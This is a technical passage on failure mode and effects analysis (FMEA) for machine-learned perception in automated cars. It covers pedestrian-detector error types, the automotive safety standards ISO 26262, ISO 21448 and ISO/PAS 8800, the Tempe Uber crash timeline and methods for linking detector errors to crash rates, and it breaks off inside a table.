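| Error type | Definition | Failure mode above |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | A real object that the detector has not found, even with a wrong class or a poor box | Missed |
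| Background | A box whose IoU with every real object is at most 0.1 | Invented |
| Localisation | The right class, with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Misplaced |
| Classification | The wrong class, with an IoU of at least 0.5 | Misclassified |
| Duplicate | A good box for an object that a higher-scoring box has already matched | None |

A sixth type covers boxes with both the wrong class and a poor position. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) notes that only missed, localisation and classification errors can be tied to a particular real object. A team that starts from a person on the road therefore has three FMEA rows to consider, while background and duplicate errors start from a box the detector has output.

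"Duplicate" is the only measured error missing from the pedestrian column. A team could add it as "one person counted twice" under the guideword "more", which is the closest match. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that repeated detections of one pedestrian are less of a problem than false detections scattered around the scene.

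The localisation error has no guideword, and it covers only part of what "misplaced" means. A box in an image shows direction well but distance poorly, so a person reported at 48 metres instead of 40 could have a perfect box. Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, adapted the error types to positions in space. They accept a detection less than 2 metres from the real object, and call it a localisation error if it is farther away but within 4 metres of an object of the same class. Under that rule, the person reported at 48 metres counts as two errors, a missed pedestrian and an invented one, although an FMEA team would probably see a single misplaced pedestrian.

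None of these types corresponds to "early", "late", "intermittent" or "reverse". The score that Bolya and colleagues analyse pools the detections from all images and sorts them by the detector's confidence, so the order of the images doesn't affect it. One detector might miss a person in 20 consecutive images, and another might miss the same person in every other image out of 40. Both have 20 misses, but at 20 images a second the first loses the person for a full second, while the other detects the person intermittently.

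Some measures cover time or motion. *Black-box Error Diagnosis in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, lists a toolkit with metrics for detection in video. *TIVE* (2022) found few tools for analysing the errors of systems that outline objects in video, and offers one. The scoring rules of the driving dataset nuScenes include the average error in velocity, and *SIREN-Bench* (2026) reports an error of more than 3.1 metres per second for every detector it tested in scenes with emergency vehicles. But an average error doesn't show whether the system reversed a person's direction. The error is 3 metres per second if the system reports a person walking at 1.5 metres per second as walking the opposite way at the same speed, and also if it reports a person standing still as running at 3 metres per second. The velocity error also covers only objects that the detector found.

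The usual scores don't distinguish "two merged into one" from an ordinary miss, because they typically count it as one correct detection and one miss. "Late" would be easy to measure on labelled sequences by recording how far away each person was when the detector first found them.

The error types fit lanes less well because lanes are not represented as boxes. A team could measure the sideways distance between the estimated and real lanes at, say, 10, 30 and 50 metres ahead. This would reveal a biased curvature or an estimate that follows a neighbouring lane, but the team would also need the age of each result to tell a frozen curve from a biased one.

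### How the errors divide among the types

Bolya and colleagues measure each type of error by how much the detector's mean average precision rises when their program corrects every error of that type. Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalizes false detections. The program measures each gain from the original score, so the gains are not percentages of all errors and need not add up to the points missing from a perfect score.

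Recent results differ on which error types lower a detector's score most. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (February 2026) reports that, for a detector of small objects in drone images, misses lowered the score by 10.2 points and background errors by 6.4, the two largest losses. *Bridging Object Detection and Segmentation with Polygon Detection Transformers* (March 2026) reports that, for a detector that draws outlines, localisation errors lowered the score by more than 8.7 points and misses by 4.2. This is partly because the detector found difficult objects that another had missed but outlined some of them poorly, so those objects counted as localisation errors instead of misses.

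The choice of threshold matters even more for pedestrians, because they are small. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one detector on camera images and another on data from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In their October 2026 results on nuScenes, both detectors missed the same 37.1% of labelled pedestrians, and the camera detector alone missed 57.9%. For objects of all classes, the share that neither found rose from 5.2% within 10 metres to 58.3% beyond 50 metres.

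Cao and colleagues' "neither" category includes misplaced pedestrians as well as missed ones, so these alarming figures don't show how many people the detectors overlooked. An object counts as found only if the two boxes, seen from above, have an IoU greater than 0.3. For a person who takes up a square 0.6 metres wide, a sideways error of about a third of a metre is enough to miss that threshold. An FMEA team could not copy this mixed category into a single row.

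Lowering a detector's confidence threshold also makes "missed" errors rarer and "invented" errors more common. In experiments from 2022, Feifel and colleagues trained 44 pedestrian detectors and tested them on images of city streets. They singled out 348 clearly visible pedestrians within 22 metres, roughly the distance a car needs for emergency braking at 30 km/h. When they accepted every detection with a confidence above 0.01, 37 of the detectors found all 348 people and the other seven missed one each. But the detectors also produced many "ghosts", the researchers' name for detections unrelated to any pedestrian. With each detector set to the highest threshold that kept its nearby misses to a minimum, even the best one produced 0.48 ghosts per image. At 20 images a second, that would be about ten ghosts a second before any later software filtered them out.

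The labels contain errors too. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) examined the training images of KITTI, a long-established driving dataset, and reported 17,371 missing boxes, 5,533 misaligned boxes and 829 boxes with the wrong class. An object that the detector appears to invent may therefore be a real one that nobody labelled. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) estimates how likely each predicted box is to be wrong, but had to assess missed objects separately because they leave no box to examine.

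An error's type also doesn't show what went wrong inside the detector. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that localisation errors came mainly from the part that classifies objects, not the part that positions the boxes.

### The missed pedestrian at night

At night, missed pedestrians seem to be the main problem. *MobileOcc* (2025), a dataset for mobile robots, describes a manual check of 300 day and night images. In the dark, the detector missed a larger share of the people present, but most of its detections were still correct, so misses outnumbered false detections.

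There is little direct evidence from roads. Xie and colleagues recorded motorway roadworks by day and by night. By day, a camera-only detector had an average precision of 0.12 for pedestrians, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for a lidar detector. The night recordings contained 39 boxes showing only two people, which was too few to score. According to *NightSteps* (2026), a new dataset of pedestrians at night, it is unclear how well existing models predict whether someone will cross in low light, because such data is scarce.

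The row for the running example can now be more precise than "misses pedestrian". The car is driving at 50 km/h on an unlit road, and a person is crossing ahead. The camera works and delivers a dark but valid image, and the detector outputs a new list of detections 20 times a second.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Detect pedestrians: report every person on the road within 60 m, including on unlit roads |
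| Failure mode | Missed: no entry for a person crossing ahead in at least 20 consecutive lists (one second) |

The distances are for illustration, but they are not arbitrary. Feifel and colleagues calculate their braking distance in metres from the speed *v* in metres per second:

distance = 6 + *v*² / (2 × 0.3 × 9.81) + 0.4*v*

The 6 metres combine a safety margin with the distance from the car's rear axle to its front, 0.3 is a cautious value for road grip, and 0.4 seconds is the processing time. At 50 km/h the result is about 45 metres. A car that should detect someone at 60 metres therefore has 15 metres to spare, which it covers in 1.1 seconds.

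Shorter gaps belong in the row for flickering. If the list contains the person but labels them as a post or puts them on the pavement, the failure is a misclassification or a misplacement. Predicting whether someone at the kerb is about to step into the road is a separate function with its own failure modes.

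## Is a wrong output a failure when nothing is broken?

In the worksheet row for the missed pedestrian, the camera delivers a valid image and the car's computer does the network's arithmetic correctly. The person is missing from the list because of the values the network learned in training. A replacement computer using the same values would miss the same person.

Whether missing a person on the road is a failure depends on whose intent the output departs from. The car runs the network exactly as released, as the engineers who installed it intended, but the team that filled in the function column intended the car to report every person on the road within 60 metres. A functional FMEA judges failures against the stated function, so the miss belongs in the worksheet. Analysts who follow ISO 26262 may still leave it out, because that standard covers only malfunctions.

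### A lane-centering study without perception errors

Becker and colleagues' 2018 study for NHTSA left out errors that occur when nothing is broken. They analysed a generic lane-centering system, which detects the lane, compares the car's position with the path it should follow, and sends a correction request to the steering system. They used HAZOP and the first half of STPA to find hazards, then functional FMEA and the second half of STPA to find causes.

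For the HAZOP, they listed 24 functions, such as "detect left lane markings", and applied seven guidewords to each: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested and locked. They found four to ten malfunctions per function. "Locked" covers the frozen lane estimate. For the function that calculates the steering correction, it describes a correction that stays the same wherever the car is in its lane.

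In the first half of STPA, they examined six commands, three from the control module and three from the driver, and asked when each would be unsafe. For example, it would be unsafe for the module to give no steering command when the car needs to move back towards its path. After merging the results of both methods, they had five hazards for the whole vehicle: the system could steer too little, steer too much, switch off unexpectedly, hand control to or from the driver badly, or interfere with another vehicle system.

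| Analysis | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 24 functions | 153 malfunctions, 113 of them hazardous |
| STPA, first half | 6 commands | 48 unsafe control actions |
| Functional FMEA | 13 subsystems and components | 53 failure modes, 211 potential faults |
| STPA, second half | 48 unsafe control actions | 1,005 causal factors |

The counts can't be used to rank the methods because they measure different things. About 600 of the 1,005 causal factors are outside disturbances or interference from neighbouring parts, such as vibration, moisture and electromagnetic noise, which the analysts considered for one component or connection after another.

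The FMEA rows end with the causes, which are the fourth step of the worksheet. One row for the control module has the failure mode "torque/yaw calculation failure", with causes that include a hardware fault, a broken or shorted connection, a firmware crash and a fault in the algorithm's calculation. The lane detection sensors have six failure modes and 22 potential faults.

The study excludes failures of the sensors, or of the software that combines their data, unless faulty electronics cause them. Becker and colleagues give perception failures and poor lighting as examples of what they left out. As a result, the checklist of causes in their appendices has only one entry under "sensor measurement inaccurate", a misaligned or wrongly positioned sensor, and does not include worn lane markings or low sun.

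But the HAZOP includes the malfunction "sensor does not detect the environment", with leaving the lane as a possible consequence. The car would drift in the same way whether a wire broke or the sun blinded the camera. The exclusion therefore removed causes from the analysis but left the failure modes in place. A team revising the worksheet could keep most of the failure-mode column and add the missing causes.

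Drivers can't easily tell the two kinds of cause apart either. Becker and colleagues reviewed 12 complaints to NHTSA from owners of cars with lane-keeping or lane-centering systems. The most common complaint was that the system was unavailable or had not intervened when needed. Most of the owners who gave a cause blamed the software, though the analysts caution that owners may not know how the system works.

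### What the highway chauffeur study added

In 2018, Becker and colleagues noted that incorrect perception needed a separate analysis. Three of them carried one out in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020). They examined a generic "highway chauffeur", which drives the car on motorways while a person stays ready to take over on request, and this time they assumed that the electronics had no faults.

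They identified four hazards: leaving the lane, changing into an occupied space, stopping a lane change halfway, and interfering with a more important safety system. They looked for triggering events, circumstances that could lead a fault-free system into one of these hazards. They found 59 that exceed the limits of the sensors, algorithms or other parts of the system, and 22 that involve foreseeable misuse by the driver. They proposed 126 countermeasures.

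Ten of the events concern the camera. For instance, snow or dirt may cover the lane markings, or shadows and reflections may hide them. Other events involve a reasonable strategy used in the wrong situation. When markings are missing, a car can follow the vehicle in front, but that vehicle may be swerving. As a countermeasure, the analysts propose comparing that vehicle's path with surrounding landmarks. To prompt ideas, they compiled 210 variables describing roads, weather and road users, many of them from the US database of fatal crashes. They ran no simulations or road tests, and present the events as examples, not a complete list.

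In the combined process, the two kinds of analysis share a system definition, hazard search and risk assessment, then split into two branches. In one, analysts use functional FMEA and STPA to look for malfunctions. In the other, they work from the known limits of the sensors and algorithms, using STPA but not functional FMEA. The missed pedestrian would fall in this second branch.

That was a choice, not a limit of the method. The industry specialists Becker and colleagues interviewed for the chauffeur study said they use FMEA, among other techniques, to find situations that a fault-free system cannot handle. The study also allows a single STPA to cover both branches, with the analysts assigning each cause to the right branch afterwards. A functional FMEA could work the same way.

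However, the definition of the system has to specify the types of sensor and describe the main algorithms, which ISO 26262 does not require at this stage. An analyst who doesn't know whether the car will use a camera or radar can't say whether glare matters. A functional FMEA has the advantage that it can start before anyone has chosen the parts, but for a learned function, engineers can fill in only the early columns at that point. They can write "misses a pedestrian" immediately, but must wait until the technology is chosen to list most of the circumstances in which it will happen.

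### How the standards divide the ground

ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults, such as a failed chip, and systematic faults, such as a programming mistake. It assumes that the function would be safe if the system worked as intended. ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when that assumption is wrong. ISO (2022) replaced the preliminary version that the chauffeur study had used and extended it to every level of driving automation. The standard's subject is the functional insufficiency, which takes two forms:

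- An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. The standard's example is a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included the sign in the specification.
- A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor.

An insufficiency can have no effect until a triggering condition activates it. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance made the sign look like a vehicle. When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one element, such as a pedestrian detector, the result is an "output insufficiency", which may or may not make the whole car behave dangerously.

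The standard defines intended behaviour as the behaviour the developer considers normal, given the technology's inherent limits. This definition could mislead an FMEA team. If a developer knows that a camera detector performs poorly beyond 40 metres at night, missing someone at 50 metres could count as intended behaviour. A team that copied this into its function column would not count the miss as a failure. The column should state what the car needs, and the team should identify the detector's known limits during the analysis.

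*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) combines the two approaches for components that use AI. According to ISO's summary, it addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. It applies more widely than ISO 21448, which concerns systems that must understand their surroundings. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

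The document is a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard, and ISO already lists it for revision. It leaves the analysis of vehicle hazards to the older standards and focuses its own safety analysis on insufficiencies. It also includes an annex on identifying software units inside neural networks. The specification sets few detailed requirements because the technology changes quickly and has so many uses. Instead, each project has to argue, with evidence, that its AI components are safe enough.

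A functional FMEA row does not fall neatly under any one of these documents, because the same failure mode can have causes in each. For the missed pedestrian, four possible causes would divide as follows:

| Why the person is missing from the list | Older standard | Term in ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| A damaged memory chip corrupts some of the network's values | ISO 26262, random hardware fault | Random hardware error |
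| A programming mistake in the step that removes duplicate detections deletes the person's entry | ISO 26262, systematic fault | Systematic error |
| The network runs as released but does not pick out a dark coat on an unlit road | ISO 21448, performance insufficiency | Output insufficiency |
| Nobody specified that the detector should report people lying on the road | ISO 21448, insufficiency of specification | Output insufficiency |

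The failure mode and the danger to the pedestrian are the same in all four cases, so it makes sense to keep one row and mark each cause with the standard that governs it. If one team keeps a worksheet for malfunctions and another for insufficiencies, each may assume that the other has dealt with a cause that could belong in either.

Some causes could be classed as either systematic faults or functional insufficiencies. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, and separates the two mainly because they need different countermeasures. For example, the people who labelled the training images might have overlooked many pedestrians in the dark, so that the network learned to overlook them too. Salay and colleagues would call this a fault in the training set, which ISO 26262 could cover, but an analyst could also call it a performance insufficiency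 of the network. Either way, the countermeasure is to correct the labels and retrain the network.

### Can a part without a safety rating cause a hazard?

The division also affects which functions receive an analysis. Under ISO 26262, analysts rate each hazardous situation for severity (S0 to S3), exposure, or how often the car is in that situation (E0 to E4), and controllability, or how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (C0 to C3). A table turns the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D the most demanding. Low combinations receive the label QM, for "quality management", which means the standard adds no safety requirements to ordinary quality procedures.

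Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that engineers wrongly treat QM parts as harmless. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways but requires them to keep supervising the car. An AI module checks whether the car is on a suitable road, and the feature becomes available only if it is.

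In their case, the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway. The module wrongly reports that the car is on the motorway, the system offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The car then calculates a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object. In FMEA terms, the module's failure mode is a commission, since it reports a suitable road when the car is not on one.

Abbaspour and colleagues rated the wrong activation S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262, which gives QM because the event was rare enough to avoid a safety level. Under ISO 21448 they gave it the same severity and controllability, but it still needed further assessment. That standard requires this for any hazardous event with severity and controllability both above zero, and does not consider exposure at this stage. They conclude that every AI perception component should have a full assessment under ISO 21448,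 whatever its ISO 26262 rating.

The case supports the conclusion only in part. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed for the example that the remaining risk was unacceptably high, so they showed that the two procedures can disagree but not that the feature was dangerous. The QM rating is also debatable. They justified it by making the driver responsible for activating the feature safely. In the lane-centering study, Becker and colleagues were more cautious about supervised systems. They assessed designs that let the driver's attention wander as a separate case, and gave all five hazards level D there. If the hands-off driver could not regain control in time, controllability would become C3, which combined with S2 and E2 gives level A. A stricter ISO 26262 analysis might therefore have caught the problem by itself.

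The example is more convincing as a warning about what an FMEA team might overlook. A module that checks what road the car is on doesn't steer or brake, so a team could easily leave it out of the FMEA table, even though its output determines whether the driver lets go of the wheel.

It also shows how hard it is to say what counts as one failure. Abbaspour and colleagues propose that the module should classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. They also want it to calculate its confidence at least five times a second, which gives 180,000 results in ten hours. An error rate of 1% would allow 1,800 wrong results. If these all came in a row and counted as one false classification, the module could be wrong for six minutes without breaking either limit. The requirement also needs a maximum duration, like the one-second gap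 specified in the missed-pedestrian row.

### Can anyone specify what a pedestrian is?

So far the team has been able to recognise a departure from intent because someone could say what the right output was. For some functions, that may not be possible. Salay and colleagues report an argument to this effect from *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues. As they report it, ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify a component's behaviour in full and then check each stage of the design against the specification, but functions that perceive the surroundings, such as recognising a pedestrian, may be "inherently unspecifiable".

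Salay and colleagues accept this and use it to argue for machine learning. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and people seem to learn such categories partly from examples, because rules capture them only in part. If no complete rule exists, learning from examples may be the only way to build the function. They suggest that the standard could require conventional programming wherever engineers can fully specify a function, and relax the requirement for a complete specification where they can't.

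They recommend several partial specifications in place of a complete one. The top-level requirement, "identify pedestrians", is abstract but can still be linked to the hazard of hitting someone. Engineers can specify what the training data must contain and check that it does. They can also state properties that every pedestrian has. For example, if no pedestrian is more than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall, software can reject any taller detection as false.

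The height rule helps catch invented pedestrians, but it can't catch the missed person crossing the unlit road, because someone with no entry in the list has no height to check. Rules about time help a little more. A person standing in the road can't vanish within a twentieth of a second, so software can detect a flickering entry, but only after the detector has found the person once. For someone it never finds, the car needs other evidence. Salay and colleagues propose adding a second pedestrian recogniser with a different model and different training data, so that a disagreement between the two reveals a possible error. They recommend this kind of backup for functions with a high safety level, because they doubt that better training data alone could make errors rare enough.

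The missing specification matters less to a functional FMEA than to the rest of ISO 26262. The team only needs to recognise a wrong output to fill in the failure-mode column, whereas engineers checking a design against its specification need to know the right output for every input. For example, someone looking at a recorded image can usually say whether there is a person on the road.

Some cases will still be doubtful, such as a child in a pushchair, a police officer on a horse or a life-size photograph on the side of a bus. The team has to decide whether the function should report each of them and record the decision, which gradually extends the specification. The row should be filled in even if the team has made no decision and a strict reader could say that no output is wrong, because the concept of an insufficiency of specification covers such gaps. A partial specification is therefore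 enough to begin the worksheet, but not to show that the worksheet is complete.

### When the output is a piece of writing

People who define "pedestrian" differently will still agree about whether most photographs show one, but they may disagree about whether a particular open-ended output is wrong. For example, a language model might summarise a ten-page report on a crash. The usual failure modes seem at first to apply. The summary may leave out an injury (omission), include a witness who is not in the report (commission) or give the car's speed as 50 km/h instead of the 30 km/h in the report (wrong value).

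A reader can check the speed and the witness against the report. It is harder to tell whether the omission is a failure, because any summary has to leave out most of the ten pages. An insurer assessing an injury might not need to know the condition of the road surface, but the engineer who maintains the road would. The function column therefore has to specify the reader and the purpose before anyone can say whether a missing fact is a failure. Even then, a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead through its emphasis, and only a judge can decide whether it does.

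Partial specifications also help here. Pan and colleagues, who extend FMEA to generative AI, mention a report for the Australian government that contained an invented court quotation and references to nonexistent works. Software or a clerk could find both errors by looking up each quotation and reference, without judging the report's quality. But such checks catch only errors that break a rule someone can state, and Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main challenges for AI reliability.

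Their own definition differs from that of a functional FMEA in two ways. They count a correct answer as a failure if the system wrote invalid reasoning before giving it. A functional FMEA covers failures in outputs, so it would include the written reasoning only if someone relies on it, such as a reviewer who reads it before approving the summary. They also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the task to a person, whereas an analyst applying the guideword "no" would record the missing summary as an omission. The team can avoid the conflict by stating in the function column when the system may decline.

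The measured failure rate then depends on who judges the outputs and what rule they use. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 summaries and each lists ten as misleading, but only six are on both lists. The failure rate is 6% if a failure needs both reviewers and 14% if one is enough. A worksheet that includes "misleading summary" as a failure mode therefore has to include the rule for judging it.

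## How can the effect of a failure mode be judged?

The effect of a detector missing a pedestrian depends on the scene, on how long the miss lasts, and on what the tracking, planning and braking functions do in the meantime. The car may hit the person, brake late, or drive past someone who was never in its way. By contrast, a window motor that turns too slowly makes the window close slowly every time.

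A single severity rating cannot show how much a failure's effect depends on the situation. If the team rates the worst case, almost every row of a pedestrian detector gets a 10, and the ratings no longer help the team choose between rows. If it rates the typical case, most misses get a 1, because usually nobody is in the way. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) treats an accident as a perception failure that coincides with a road hazard. It defines a hazard as a gap between vehicles that could close in under five seconds if the one in front slowed and the one behind sped up. In drone recordings of German motorways, hazards lasted about 4 seconds on average, with about 18 seconds between them. By that definition, failing to detect the vehicle ahead would have had no immediate effect about four-fifths of the time.

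### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and published the timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

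The car was travelling at about 72 km/h on a dry road with street lighting, and it had lidar, radar and cameras. The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres ahead. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
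| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Those positions would have shown steady movement towards the car's lane.

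Whether the errors were harmless or fatal depended on how long they lasted. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², building up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits. It was still about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision, so a correct prediction then could have made all the earlier errors harmless. One second later, it had about 28 metres left and needed about 40, so it could no longer have stopped in time within those limits.

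The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back the brakes for one second so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

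In FMEA terms, the delay was a control against detecting objects that did not exist, but it worsened the effect of detecting a pedestrian late or misclassifying one. A team that assessed each FMEA row separately could easily overlook this.

The outcome also depended on equipment separate from the detector. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

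After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and brake without the earlier delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Because Uber made several changes at once and the new version also classified the woman correctly, the simulation doesn't show how much difference keeping the earlier positions made.

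### The row that could have held it

Two failure modes from the pedestrian column occurred in the Tempe crash. The detector misclassified the woman, and its output flickered, though only the class changed and she stayed detected. A third, the wrong direction of motion, appeared in the path prediction. "Missed" did not occur, so the running example's row would not have covered this crash. However, she becomes visible in the forward camera recordings only about two seconds before impact, so a car with only cameras might have detected her too late instead.

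A team could have written this row beforehand:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Detect pedestrians |
| Failure mode | Flickering class: the label of a person crossing ahead keeps changing |
| Effect on path prediction | It loses the person's earlier positions at each change and predicts someone standing still or moving along a lane |
| Effect on the car | It does not brake until the person is in its lane, and may hit them |

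The team can think of the failure mode from the guideword "intermittent" alone. But to fill in the effects, someone on the team has to know that the path predictor discards an object's history when its class changes. The path predictor is a separate function, which other engineers may have built. The same flickering between classes would matter much less in a car that brakes for any object moving into its path, whatever its class.

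The path predictor also needs its own row. Uber's design did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software could still predict a crossing from someone's speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Under ISO 21448, the missing goal would be an insufficiency of specification.

### When does a deviation become a wrong value?

Unlike a label, which is either right or wrong, an estimate of lane curvature is always slightly wrong. Molloy and McDermid describe a hazardous state as one in which the car's model of its surroundings differs "significantly" from reality, because every such model is approximate and slightly out of date. An FMEA team has to specify, as a number, how large a difference counts as significant.

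For curvature, the number can come from the lane width. By the lane formula used earlier, a curvature error of 0.001 per metre shifts the estimated lane sideways by ½ × 0.001 × 40² = 0.8 metres at 40 metres ahead. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has (3.5 − 1.9) / 2 = 0.8 metres on each side, so the shift equals the whole margin. Yet 0.001 per metre is only the difference between a straight road and a bend of one-kilometre radius.

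Turning the formula round gives the largest error that keeps the vehicle in its lane, 2 × margin / distance². It changes considerably with the circumstances:

| Vehicle and lane | Margin on each side | Distance | Largest curvature error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 3.5 m lane | 0.8 m | 40 m | 0.0010 per metre |
| Car, 3.5 m lane | 0.8 m | 20 m | 0.0040 per metre |
| Car, 3 m lane at roadworks | 0.55 m | 40 m | 0.0007 per metre |
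| Truck 2.5 m wide, 3.5 m lane | 0.5 m | 40 m | 0.0006 per metre |

The distance here is how far the vehicle travels before something corrects the error. At 20 metres per second, it travels 40 metres in two seconds. If a new estimate arrives every 0.05 seconds, the car travels one metre between estimates, and a single bad estimate moves it sideways by about half a millimetre in that time. The same error in every estimate for two seconds takes it to the edge of the lane. This calculation assumes that the car follows only the estimated curve. If the steering also responds to the car's measured position in the lane, it will start to correct the drift while the curvature estimate is still wrong.

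"Wrong curvature" is therefore incomplete as a failure mode. A usable entry would be "curvature wrong by at least 0.001 per metre, in the same direction, for two seconds at 72 km/h". A cautious team would set the limit lower, since this one leaves no margin.

Where no simple formula exists, a team can find the limit by simulation. In *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add position errors of various sizes to a driving model's input, simulate scenes such as another car cutting in, and calculate the speed of any collision. They set the requirement at the largest error that keeps the collision within an acceptable severity.

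Yu and colleagues treat a wrong class label in the same way. Planning software may predict the movements of a truck and a car with different formulas, so a wrong label leads to a wrong predicted position, as it did in Tempe. The team can then measure the label's effect in metres. But a limit found this way applies to a particular driving model, because a more robust model can tolerate larger errors.

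### Linking detector errors to crashes

Engineers often present the evidence for an automated car as a safety case, a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out that such arguments can fail to connect a component's performance to the safety of the whole car. In one example it discusses, the safety case claims that the car will have at most 89 crashes per million miles and that one component, a detector, correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. It doesn't explain how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

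The Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a proposed linking argument. Its example is a car with a lidar detector that approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h.

1. Set a limit on the crashes that detector errors may cause.
2. Divide the limit among the dangerous situations in the vehicle's hazard analysis, and reserve a share for situations that the analysis missed. *The stopped car ahead is one such situation.*
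3. Work out which sequences of errors could cause a crash in each situation. *At least 14 images must miss the stopped car.*
4. Separate the conditions that make those errors more likely without changing how the car has to drive, such as rain or poor light. *The example separates crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, from all others.*
5. In test images for each condition, count only the errors that belong to the dangerous sequence. *A missed car directly ahead counts, and errors on all other objects do not.*

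The figure of 14 depends on the car as much as on the detector. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find that the shortest interruption in braking that could cause a crash was 0.48 seconds, starting 19.65 metres from the stopped car. At ten images a second, that is five images. The tracking software keeps an object in its list until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, which adds nine more images.

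For each situation, they then multiply three quantities:

crash rate = rate of the situation × chance of the error sequence in that situation × chance that the sequence ends in a crash

They set the last quantity to 1. This is cautious because 14 or more misses may be harmless if they are spread out; for example, the tracking software can bridge two separate runs of nine. They also need to show that no other sequence of detector errors could cause the crash, and suggest FMEA as one source of evidence. An FMEA can therefore contribute to the linking argument as well as take its failure effects from that argument.

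The basic method has only one severity level, a crash. To cover several levels, Salay and colleagues would repeat the argument for each one. Their example is a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If the oncoming car is faster, the crash is more severe, and fewer missed images may be enough to cause it. An FMEA team would have to change both the severity rating and the duration in the failure mode.

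Before starting, the team needs the hazard analysis, an estimate of how often each situation arises, the car's braking and acceleration, and the rules of the tracking software. It doesn't need to know how the network works. If engineers retrain the network, they must repeat the tests in the last step, but the dangerous sequences remain the same. If they change the brakes or the tracking software, the figure of 14 is no longer valid.

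### Working back from the crash

MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors, 2024) derives the dangerous sequences more systematically. SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, is the subject of ISO 21448. Engineers using MoSAFE start with the behaviour of the whole car and work back towards the detector. The interrupted-braking example among the standard failure modes came from this method.

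They first model the scene and the way the car should drive, and check that the intended driving is safe. Then they insert a hazardous behaviour, such as a gap in braking, and calculate how fast the car would hit the obstacle. Finally, they convert the impact speed to a severity class from ISO 26262. For a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the worst cases are:

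| Total gap in braking | Highest impact speed | Severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No crash | None |
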